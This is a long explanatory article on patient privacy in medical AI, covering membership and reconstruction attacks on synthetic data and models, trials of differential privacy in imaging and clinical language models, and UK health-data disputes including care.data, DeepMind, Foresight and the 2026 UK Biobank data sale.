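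Yao and colleagues then ran their attack on every person in one census dataset to see whether only the outliers were at risk. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of the people in the dataset. None of the data was medical, but hospital records usually contain more details per person than a census, so there is little reason to expect the distance test to work better on them.

The check can itself leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro consider an attacker who can use the generator and see the test scores for any file they submit. The scores are exact, so comparing the results for a file with and without one record reveals whether that record is close to a real one. Ganev and De Cristofaro repeated this to reconstruct between 78% and 100% of the unusual records in each dataset. The attack worked even on generators trained with differential privacy, because the scores were calculated directly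 from the real data. It requires access to the software, which a customer or employee might have, so someone who downloads only a single finished file cannot carry it out.

### Four generators and four different tests

Researchers who build generators of patient timelines usually report testing them against a privacy attack. In November 2026, Stibbe and colleagues compared four well-known generators whose developers had all published "membership inference" results, and found that each team had measured something different.

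| Generator | How the test picks out training patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | Fits a second model to the synthetic data, and classifies patients by how well that model predicts their visits | AUC 0.505 |
| HALO | Compares diagnosis codes visit by visit, and flags the half of patients closest to a synthetic record | 50.1% and 49.2% correct |
| CEHR-GPT | Ignores the order, timing and repetition of events, and flags patients within a fixed distance of a synthetic record | 49.97% correct |
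| RawMed | Compares the records' text position by position, and flags patients within an unreported distance | 49.8% and 49.7% correct |

All the results are close to guessing, but some of the tests could hardly have produced anything else. Only 7% of patients fell within CEHR-GPT's fixed distance. If half of the patients tested were in the training data, and all of the flagged 7% were among them, the test would still have been right only 57% of the time. A difference in sex and race alone accounted for most of the permitted distance. RawMed's method would treat two nearly identical histories as very different if one had an extra event near the start, because every later event would be misaligned.

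HALO's developers also tried a second attack, based on the probability that the model assigns to each patient's record. This is closer to the attacks that worked on diagnostic models, but the developers again scored it as an average over all patients. Stibbe and colleagues therefore recommend checking patients one at a time, using random markers like those in their tests of timeline models.

### What researchers test and what experts recommend

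Many developers of synthetic health data don't test its privacy. Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, examined 73 studies of synthetic medical tables published between 2018 and July 2024. Privacy was a reason for using synthetic data in 67 of them, but only 31 of those measured it according to the review's text, or 27 according to its flow chart. In comparison, 70 of the 73 measured whether the data were useful. Most of the privacy tests relied on how similar the synthetic data were to the real data, and some studies treated that similarity as a sign of both quality and privacy risk.

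Pilgram and colleagues tried to settle what a proper test should be. They put a series of statements to 13 privacy specialists, who rated them anonymously over three rounds and saw the group's ratings after each one. The panel agreed on ten of the eleven statements, including these:

- Data holders should not use similarity on its own to report privacy.
- They should test every record, because nobody can reliably pick out the vulnerable ones beforehand.
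- They should compare guesses about a patient's diagnosis with guesses about held-out patients.
- Epsilon is not a meaningful measure of risk unless it is close to zero, and even then the holder should run the same tests.

The panel could not agree on whether the suggested limit for membership risk was right. The organisers wanted technical judgements, so they included no patients, and the panel did not address how much risk patients would accept.

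The team's simulations also showed that a test can easily understate the risk. They matched real people to synthetic records in ten health datasets, using every possible combination of 20 details. The attack's measured success fell sharply when it required all 20 to match, because a synthetic record rarely agrees with a real one on everything. Many studies treat an attacker who knows all 20 details as the worst case, but one who looks for the right five may do better.

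Another simulation tested the standard example of an attacker who discovers that someone has HIV because their record was in an HIV dataset. The training data contained 1,000 patients drawn from 2,172 simulated young people with HIV in Ottawa. In most tests, the targets come from the same group as the training data, but an attacker who knows that someone belongs to this group already knows the diagnosis. If the attacker has to choose from all 322,835 young people in the city, only one in 323 was in the training data, and a much smaller share of the attacker's positive results are right. The usual tests therefore overstate how reliably an attacker could discover HIV, though a correct result would do far more harm when the attacker doesn't already know the diagnosis.

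### When synthetic data protect patients

Many studies find low risks. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports AUCs between 0.496 and 0.502 for membership attacks on data for four diseases. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* reports AUCs of about 0.50 for every method tested. These AUCs are averages, and any file would meet the second study's other privacy target, a minimum distance of zero or more. Still, together with Stadler's results for randomly chosen people and Zhang's results, they are good evidence that a typical patient in a well-made synthetic table faces little risk from the attacks tried so far.

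Synthetic data also have uses that require little accuracy. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes researchers who write and test their code on a synthetic file, then run it on the real records in a restricted system. Students can also use a synthetic file to learn to analyse hospital data. For these purposes a file needs the right columns and plausible values. The data holder can make one from a published list of fields and permitted codes without using any patient's record, so the file cannot leak one.

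Research that draws conclusions from the synthetic file itself is harder to make safe. Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's risk of death on a five-grade scale and tested them on real patients.

| Data used to train the model | Correct, from 1,000 records | Correct, from 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, with differential privacy (epsilon of 10) | 62.0% | 68.4% |

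With 5,000 records, differentially private synthetic data performed only half a percentage point worse than ordinary synthetic data. But that was at an epsilon of 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee. At a stricter epsilon of 0.1, the synthetic data overstated the share of patients in one risk grade by up to 15 percentage points.

Kaabachi and colleagues are more hopeful about newer generators, which add noise to selected counts and build artificial records from the noisy counts. In some comparisons these have outperformed generators with no privacy protection, yet hardly any of the medical studies in the review used them. The review also cites work arguing that even a weak formal guarantee protects well against practical attacks. This is in some tension with the panel's view of epsilon, although two panel members, Fabian Prasser and Jean Louis Raisaro, also worked on the review. Both groups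 still want data holders to test the finished synthetic data.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. To hide whether one person is in a count at an epsilon of 0.1, a generator has to add noise that typically changes the count by about 10, even if it uses its whole privacy allowance on that count. This makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000 people with diabetes, but a group of 12 people with a rare liver disease could appear as 2 or 22. A generator has to divide its allowance among many counts, so the noise in each is larger still.

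Generators without such protection also serve these patients badly. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) note in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* that image generators often fail to learn rare diseases, uncommon medical devices and less common ethnicities, and also risk memorising individual patients. A patient with a rare disease could therefore have her scan copied into the synthetic collection, even if the collection has too few varied examples of the disease for anyone to study it.

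## Trials of differential privacy on medical models

Differential privacy limits memorisation by capping how much any one record can change the trained model. The cap is mathematically proven, so researchers mostly debate how tight it has to be and how much diagnostic accuracy a hospital should give up for it.

### Epsilon and the attacker

A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

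Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient's record, such as Joan Pettifer's, can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, including its outputs and what an attacker concludes from them. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Researchers usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

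Suppose, as in the earlier example, that models predict Joan's hepatitis C in 5% of training runs without her record and 90% of runs with it. At an epsilon of 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the 90% would have to fall below 14%. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the 90% would already be within the limit.

The same formula limits membership attacks. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people outside the training data can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of the people in it, ignoring δ.

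| Epsilon | Most members he can catch, 1% false alarms | Most members he can catch, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At an epsilon of 8 and a 1% false alarm rate, the formula limits the attacker's detection rate to 2,981%, which has no effect because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Applying the formula to the people the attacker does not flag lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is hardly better. An epsilon of 8 would also allow the likelihood ratio of 2,900 in the earlier example of Joan's X-ray.

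The limit holds whatever the attacker knows and however they analyse the model. It does not prevent ordinary inferences, such as guessing that a patient who takes insulin has diabetes.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually apply differential privacy with a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, describe how it works. For each batch of records, the program takes four steps:

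1. It computes a separate gradient for each record. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to shift each parameter to reduce the loss on that record.
2. It clips the gradients. If a gradient g is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C by multiplying it by C / ‖g‖.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and uses the result to update the model.
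4. It calculates how much of the chosen epsilon the training has used so far, and stops when none is left.

Suppose a batch has 100 patients, and C and σ are both 1. The model gave Joan's hepatitis C a low probability, so her gradient might have a length of 10, which the program cuts to 1. The noise in that direction is typically about as large, so it can hide her contribution. If the records of the other 99 patients all link insulin to diabetes, and each contributes 0.5 in the same direction, they add up to about 50 and the noise has little effect. But a pattern that only three patients share adds up to 3 at most, and the model may not learn it.

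Each training step adds to the privacy loss, which is measured by epsilon. If each of 10,000 steps has an epsilon of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100. Better accounting methods give a total of about 1, because the total they calculate grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Privacy loss also adds up across separate models trained on the same patients. If a hospital trains ten models on one dataset, each with an epsilon of 1, it can guarantee its patients only an epsilon of 10 by simple addition.

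### Patients with several records

Most trials of differential privacy on medical models protect each image or note separately, but a patient may have many. For a patient with k records, epsilon is k times as large. Women in Knolle and colleagues' audit had an average of 18 mammograms, so an epsilon of 1 per image comes to 18 for a woman with the average number. That would allow the inclusion of her images to make a training outcome up to 66 million times as likely.

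δ grows even faster, to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. In one German collection of chest X-rays, patients have about four images each. Researchers trained one model on it with an epsilon of 0.29 per image and another with 7.89, both with a δ of 0.000006. A patient with four images gets an epsilon of about 1.2 from the first model, which is still strong protection. For the second, δ comes out far above 1, so the formula guarantees her nothing.

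Developers can avoid this by combining all of a patient's gradients into one before clipping. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that protecting each person this way usually gives a more useful model than protecting each record and multiplying the privacy loss to cover all of a person's records. A patient-timeline model that treats each patient's history as one training example would protect the whole patient automatically.

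### Early failures and better starting points

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, reported discouraging results from two public American datasets, one of 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and one of 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives the AUC for each task, with epsilon in brackets. The first three rows are for linear models, which coped with the noise better than neural networks did.

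| Task | No protection | Very weak protection | Strong protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.5) |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.5) |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.87 (16 million) | 0.77 (0.9) |
| 14 conditions on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 (174,000) | 0.49 (0.8) |

The X-ray model did no better than guessing even at an epsilon of 174,000, which gives no practical privacy guarantee. Since a small amount of noise and clipping ruined the model, the team's training method must partly explain the failure.

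Later trials did much better. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) took a small network pretrained on American chest X-rays and trained it on the German collection of 193,311 X-rays. Its average AUC over eight findings was 0.897 without differential privacy, 0.874 at an epsilon of 7.89 and 0.831 at 0.29. They also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on only 975 CT scans, one per patient. Its AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.993 at an epsilon of 8 and to 0.956 at about 1.

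The model's starting point explains much of the improvement. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained the same network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. These are the average AUCs:

| What the network learned from beforehand | No protection | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 |
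|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Labelled chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

A network that already recognises ribs and lungs has less to learn from the new patients, so the noise does less damage. Pretraining matters most for small datasets. With only 12,000 training images, a network that started from chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.905 at the strictest privacy setting, and one that started from labelled photographs had 0.594. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) similarly reported that models lost about 14 points of AUC at an epsilon of 1 when they started from photographs, but only 6 at an epsilon of 0.7 when they started from MIMIC images.

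The NIH collection was one of the five, so it allows a rough comparison with the early trial. In 2020 a protected model performed no better than chance, while in 2026 the best one had an AUC of 0.737 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 0.794 without protection. The 2026 models had to detect five findings instead of 14, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The models with the best results were pretrained on chest X-rays from real patients in the MIMIC-CXR collection, and the epsilon does not cover those patients. Knolle and colleagues attacked a public model trained on the same collection. When the developer protects those patients too, the AUC drops by another 5 points (last row of the table), though at the strictest setting the model still beats any that was pretrained on photographs.

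Differential privacy has reduced accuracy more on other kinds of medical data than on X-rays. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a skin-image model whose accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and to 43% at an epsilon of 3. They conclude that medical models, especially imaging models, can remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10 but often lose a lot of accuracy at about 1.

### Clinical language models

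Language models trained with differential privacy have lost more performance. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using 44,778 notes from MIMIC-III and a Llama model with a billion parameters. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed codes and wrong ones.

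| Training | F1 | Wrong decisions per note, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.52 | 5 |
| DP-SGD, epsilon of 6 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Best protected method, epsilon of 6 | 0.33 | 11 |
| DP-SGD, epsilon of 2 | 0.26 | 17 |

The best method was distillation, in which two larger protected models write artificial notes and score them, and a smaller model learns from the results. It took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 3 hours for the unprotected model.

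A coder could not rely on a model that gets 11 decisions in 50 wrong. But the unprotected model was weak too, partly because it was small and processed only the first 512 tokens of each note. A better model might lose less accuracy. The epsilon also applies to each note, so a patient with several admissions gets less protection than its value implies.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports much smaller losses for a chatbot that answers medical questions. At an epsilon of 7, its answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as an unprotected model's did (0.154 against 0.163, not a statistically significant difference). Other language models judging the answers scored the full protected system higher than the unprotected model (2.86 against 2.40). However, the protected system had gone through an extra stage of training to improve its answers, so the scores do not show that privacy protection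 does not reduce quality. The protected models were also biased towards the most common class in a classification test.

Fine-tuning itself can reduce a model's accuracy more than the noise added for privacy. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 57% of clinical knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning on medical text, 27% after ordinary fine-tuning and 22% after fine-tuning with differential privacy. Guessing on four-choice questions would score about 25%, so these results are weak evidence of how much differential privacy lowers accuracy.

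### Who loses accuracy

Clipping and noise most affect a model's ability to learn patterns that few patients share. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks where the outcome was rare, such as death in intensive care. They also estimated how much each training patient's record helped the model predict outcomes for others. The most helpful records for predicting death were those of patients who died when the model had no protection, but those of survivors when protection was strong. For predicting Black patients' outcomes, the most helpful records came from other Black patients without protection and from white patients with it.

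These estimates varied so widely between patients that they are weak evidence about any particular group. The gap in accuracy between groups did not grow, which Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute to the protected models performing so poorly for everyone.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of AUC from differential privacy had almost no correlation (0.06) with the number of training examples of a finding. AUC fell most for findings that were already hard to diagnose. Only 3% of the training images came from patients under 30, but at an epsilon of 0.29 the AUC fell by about 5 points for them, compared with 7 for patients over 80.

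This is reassuring about age, but not about rare diseases. The correlation rests on eight findings, and even the least common appeared in 6.5% of the test images. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 might contribute only a few clipped gradients. Few other studies could settle the question. Only five of the 74 in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues examined fairness between groups, and three of those came from Tayebi Arasteh's own team.

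Patients with unusual records are also the easiest for membership attacks to detect, as Knolle and colleagues showed. Protecting them may leave a hospital with a model that fails future patients with the same disease, while training without that protection gives a better model but exposes them.

One response is to give unusual patients less protection. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this as unethical, because it would make vulnerable groups choose between predictions that might reveal an abortion and predictions that lead to worse care. They would rather measure how much privacy each patient actually loses, which for most people is well below the worst case, and adjust the clipping to give unusual patients more influence on the model. That could recover some accuracy, but not for a disease seen in only one patient.

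### The case for a very large epsilon

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should use differential privacy even if only a very large epsilon is practical. They trained models from scratch on three imaging tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1. They measure agreement with the correct diagnosis in the first two rows and overlap with the true outline of the tumour in the third.

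| Task | No protection | Epsilon of a billion or more | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 diagnoses, 1.3 million scans | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Urgent skin lesions, 10,015 photographs | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Outlining liver tumours, 131 CT scans | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the reconstruction test, the attacker ran the server that coordinates several hospitals in federated learning, and tampered with the model so that the hospitals' updates would reveal their training images. Without noise, the attacker recovered nearly every image. With noise at an epsilon of a billion, none of the reconstructions was close enough to count as successful.

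On this view, the formal limit is too pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who already has the patient's image and controls almost everything else, whereas a real attacker would want an image he does not have. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) similarly argues that a membership attack has to recover only one bit of information, while a reconstruction attack has to recover a whole record. Ziller and colleagues call it "negligent" to use no differential privacy at all, since even a huge epsilon gives some protection with almost no loss of accuracy.

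Ziller and colleagues are right that a little noise is better than none. But an epsilon of a billion guarantees nothing, so the protection has been shown only against the attacks people have tried. They acknowledge this and warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon. Membership attacks have improved a great deal, and reconstruction attacks may too.

Their test also covers only images. Noise that spoils a picture of thousands of pixels might leave a single fact intact, such as whether a patient has hepatitis C or was in a cancer study. Ziller and colleagues thought membership attacks had very little practical relevance. But Georgios Kaissis, the last author of their paper, is also a senior author of Knolle's audit, which treats revealing that someone belongs to a group with one disease as a serious disclosure and concludes that preventing it takes stronger protection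 than researchers had assumed.

Dufour and Duncan offer some support for larger values of epsilon, since their attacks had an AUC of about 0.5 at every epsilon from 2 to 6. However, the same attacks reached only 0.565 on the unprotected model, so there was little for them to detect even without differential privacy. Dufour and Duncan also reported only averages.

For chest X-rays, the newer results weaken the argument for a large epsilon. When training started from a network already trained on chest X-rays, tightening epsilon from 9 to 1 lowered AUC by less than one point on average, so a developer who has accepted the loss in accuracy at 9 has little reason not to use 1. For the liver tumours, no epsilon that offers a meaningful privacy guarantee produced a usable model. A hospital in that position has to find more data, start from a better model or control who can use the one it has.

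### Use in hospitals

The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used differential privacy, but Knolle told Physics World in 2026 that hospitals and clinics had not widely adopted the tools for it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most machine learning models in use, and perhaps all of them, had no formal privacy protection.

Ziller and colleagues think worries about accuracy are a probable reason. Small datasets make the loss of accuracy worse, and Ziller's team notes that most medical algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 examples. Aroua and colleagues point out that even a modest loss of accuracy may make a medical system unsafe to use.

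Hospitals also get confusing advice. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many studies leave out epsilon, delta or the accounting method, so a buyer often cannot compare two protected models. Their review contradicts itself on whether queries use up the privacy budget. In the discussion, they write that every query to a protected model uses some of the budget, and they advise hospitals to refuse further queries when it runs out. In the theory section, they write that queries to a finished model use none of it. The theory section is correct, because a finished model no longer uses the patients' records. Only further training on those records, or a system that consults them to answer each query, uses more of the budget.

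## Histories of health data sharing schemes

In five of the best-known British disputes over patient data, people objected to who had received the records and who had agreed to the sharing. Differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about a patient, would have made no difference to these disputes. Only one of the five schemes, Foresight, was set up to train a model, but the others held, or would have held, the kind of records used to train such models.

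### care.data, 2013 to 2016

NHS England presented care.data as a way to find out which treatments worked and where care was poor, by linking GP records to the hospital records the NHS already collected centrally. The Health and Social Care Information Centre, which held the hospital records, would collect coded diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals from every GP practice in England. It would not collect names, but it needed each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex to link the two sets of records. It would then remove or disguise those details before sharing most of the data with researchers, planners and companies.

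In January 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet about care.data, its plan to share GP records. In a BBC poll a few weeks later, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. The leaflet had no opt-out form, so patients who objected had to contact their practice. Doctors' organisations protested that patients knew too little about the plan, and in February NHS England postponed it. Days later the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Information Centre's predecessor had supplied 13 years of hospital records, covering 47 million patients, to a society of actuaries studying insurance risks. Those records were not part of care.data, but they gave the public an example of where GP records might end up.

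The national collection never began. The Information Centre later admitted that it had not acted on requests from about 700,000 people not to share their data, partly because the requests, as worded, would also have stopped services such as invitations to cancer screening. NHS England closed the programme in July 2016, on the day Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review proposing a simpler opt-out.

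### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, wanted an app that would warn doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. It chose DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to build the app, called Streams. From late 2015 the trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. The records were identifiable, because doctors using the app had to know which patient was in danger.

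The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented, as they do when a hospital sends a blood sample to its laboratory. That argument works for patients whose kidneys the app was monitoring, but it was not monitoring most of the 1.6 million, and DeepMind was using their records to test the software. *New Scientist* published the agreement in April 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, because it had not properly told patients about this use of their records and they would not reasonably have expected it.

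The Commissioner did not fine the trust and let it keep using the app, on condition that it establish a proper legal basis and commission an audit. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people affected. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, mainly because they had not all suffered the same loss, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024.

DeepMind's Streams app applied a standard NHS formula to blood results, and no model was trained on the patients' records. People still often cite the case as a warning about medical AI. DeepMind's reputation as an AI company probably explains much of the attention.

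### The 2021 plan for GP records

In May 2021 NHS Digital, formerly the Information Centre, announced a second attempt to collect GP records from the whole of England, starting on 1 July. The records, which would have included diagnoses relating to mental and sexual health, were to be used for planning and research. This time software would replace NHS numbers, birth dates and postcodes with codes before the records left the practice. NHS Digital could have reversed the codes where it had a legal reason, so the records would have been pseudonymised but still personal data.

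Patients had about six weeks to opt out during the pandemic, and NHS Digital relied mainly on websites and posters to inform them. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for a delay. More than a million people opted out of wider NHS data sharing in one month.

The government first moved the start of collection to September, and in July it dropped the date. It told GPs that collection would wait until patients knew more about the plan, researchers could analyse the data in a secure system without taking copies away, and NHS Digital could delete the records of people who opted out later. Deleting a record from a database is feasible, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is harder, and that problem arose four years later.

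### Foresight

Foresight's developers wanted a model that could forecast hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough for doctors to prevent some of them. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre in south London, assured the public in May 2025 that the model and all the patient data would "remain under strict NHS control".

Ellershaw, one of Foresight's developers, describes it in a poster as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Like Epic's Comet, it learns to predict the next token in a patient's coded history. The training ran on a cluster of graphics processors inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power and, according to NHS England, never had access to the data or the model.

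The team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list eight datasets with about 8 billion events from 57 million people. Becaris Publishing reports more than 10 billion events, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The first total averages about 140 events per person, and the second more than 175.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025 because of an objection about permission. GP practices had supplied their records during the pandemic for research on Covid-19. The developers knew of this restriction, which their slides mention, and Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) described the model as limited to Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the BMA and the RCGP complained that nobody had told GPs their patients' records were being used to train an AI model, and questioned whether the permission covered this use.

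The dispute is about what counts as Covid-19 research. A model that forecasts every kind of illness could help to predict who will become seriously ill with Covid-19, and the team kept the work under the same data-sharing agreement. But the benefits the team advertised, such as preventing heart attacks, have little to do with the pandemic. The GPs have the stronger argument, since limiting data to one purpose achieves little if a general-purpose model qualifies.

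Privacy experts also warned that patients might be identifiable, a problem that would remain even if every GP in England had agreed. Michael Chapman, who oversees the data for the NHS, told journalists that with rich health data it is very hard to be completely certain that "somebody couldn't be spotted in that dataset", according to DESIblitz. Luc Rocher, whose work on matching is discussed earlier, called protecting privacy in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem". He recommended keeping such models under strict NHS control, and pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* reports that he welcomed the project's safeguards. His main worry was therefore what would happen if the model left the secure environment.

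The developers told pharmaphorum that they used national data because a model has to be trained on the records of people with rare diseases if it is to help them. Feldman's argument implies that those are the records it is most likely to memorise, so including them increases this risk.

ZME Science also reports that the model was not trained on the GP records of people who had refused to share them, but that this refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. It says a person's record cannot be removed from a trained model. The team could retrain the model without that record, but it could hardly do so each time one of 57 million people changed their mind.

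A preprint on the project appeared in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the preprint contains no outputs from the secure environment, because the developers had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. The campaign group adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval since, and accuses the developers of announcing success with nothing to support the claim.

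That accusation is only partly fair. Much of the publicity for Foresight in 2025 was about what the model might do. The British Heart Foundation, for example, wrote that its insights "could transform" the understanding of heart disease risk. NHS England went further, saying that Foresight "shows the incredible potential" of AI on its data, which is hard to justify without results. medConfidential opposes the project, but if its description of the preprint is right, the public still has no measurement of how well the model predicts or how much it has memorised.

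### UK Biobank

UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that approved researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health research in the public interest. In return, UK Biobank promised to remove identifying details and to bind each research institution to a contract. The contract bars researchers from passing the data on and requires them to delete it when their project ends, usually after three years.

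From 2012, researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers, which was normal practice at the time. By 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had done so, according to the June 2026 report of UK Biobank's oversight committee. UK Biobank began building an online platform in 2020 because the complete genomes of half a million people were too large for most institutions to download and store. The tables of diagnoses and questionnaires were much smaller. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* puts them at about 20 gigabytes, which would cost a couple of pounds to download. They remained available for download until 2024, when UK Biobank moved nearly all new work to the platform and blocked downloads of its own files.

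Researchers could still download their results, since journals require them. UK Biobank relied on training and contracts to stop people from downloading participants' records as if they were results, and nobody inspected the files. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, and was developing an automated system instead. In March 2026, a month before the worst consequence came to light, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking.

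The first failures were accidents in 2025, when some researchers uploaded participants' data to public sites such as GitHub along with the analysis code that journals increasingly ask them to publish. The *Guardian* found its volunteer in one of the exposed files. UK Biobank responded by making training compulsory and scanning the sites daily, and it suspended a major American university because of one researcher's carelessness.

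On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese site for second-hand goods. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar studies. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

| Hospital linked to the listing | What the seller offered | How the data got out |
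|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | The hospital blames a postgraduate who used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participants' codes | Unexplained; a dataset from the seller belonged to a different project, in Shanghai |
| Tongji Hospital | Tables including some health outcomes | The hospital blames a temporary employee who used a registered researcher's account |

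UK Biobank could not verify these explanations independently. It believes that the sellers altered the records on the platform and exported them as if they were results. It also believes that nobody bought the data, because Alibaba removed the listings quickly. However, a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' records through one listing, and an investigator at the Beijing hospital obtained a dataset from the seller of another, so the sellers were evidently able to supply data. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all three listings, and it has no reliable way to know who else asked the sellers for data.

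On 23 April, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers at the government's request, and a minister told the House of Commons about the sale. UK Biobank did not finish writing to the 425,000 participants it could reach until 7 May, so many learned of the sale from the news. By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw, about one in 1,500. The ICO opened a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence.

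The oversight committee presented nine recommendations to the board, which accepted all of them:

1. Tell the board about a serious incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of UK Biobank's own security.
4. Review how it approves and supervises researchers, including the penalties.
5. Set up a dedicated team to look for misuse and exposed data.
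6. Get researchers to delete the copies they have downloaded, and audit the deletions.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform, with manual checks first and automated ones later.
8. Commission research, jointly with other studies, into the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The sixth recommendation deals with the largest remaining danger, the copies that institutions have already downloaded. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired have not confirmed that they deleted the data, and around 1,200 projects still legitimately held copies in April. The committee's statement that output checking should make such an incident impossible is true only of exports from the platform, because someone could still offer an old download for sale.

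The committee was not fully independent either. Its chairman also chairs UK Biobank's committees on risk and information governance, and another member chairs the committee that approves researchers. But the committee hired an outside risk expert and wrote frankly in its report about the slow response and the missing checks.

UK Biobank began trying to recall the old downloads in June, according to BioWorld's *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (2026). In July the Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance on access to genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). UK Biobank had told researchers in April to expect the platform back in early May, but its chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, later announced in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that it would reopen gradually from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Later in the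 year staff would check a limited number by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027.

The platform did not reopen in September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depended on outside experts vouching for the platform and on the government bodies that supply health records agreeing. On 22 October Collins wrote that a security company had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and those bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to discuss a staged reopening. UK Biobank has been refusing applications for new projects and hopes to accept them again in late 2026.

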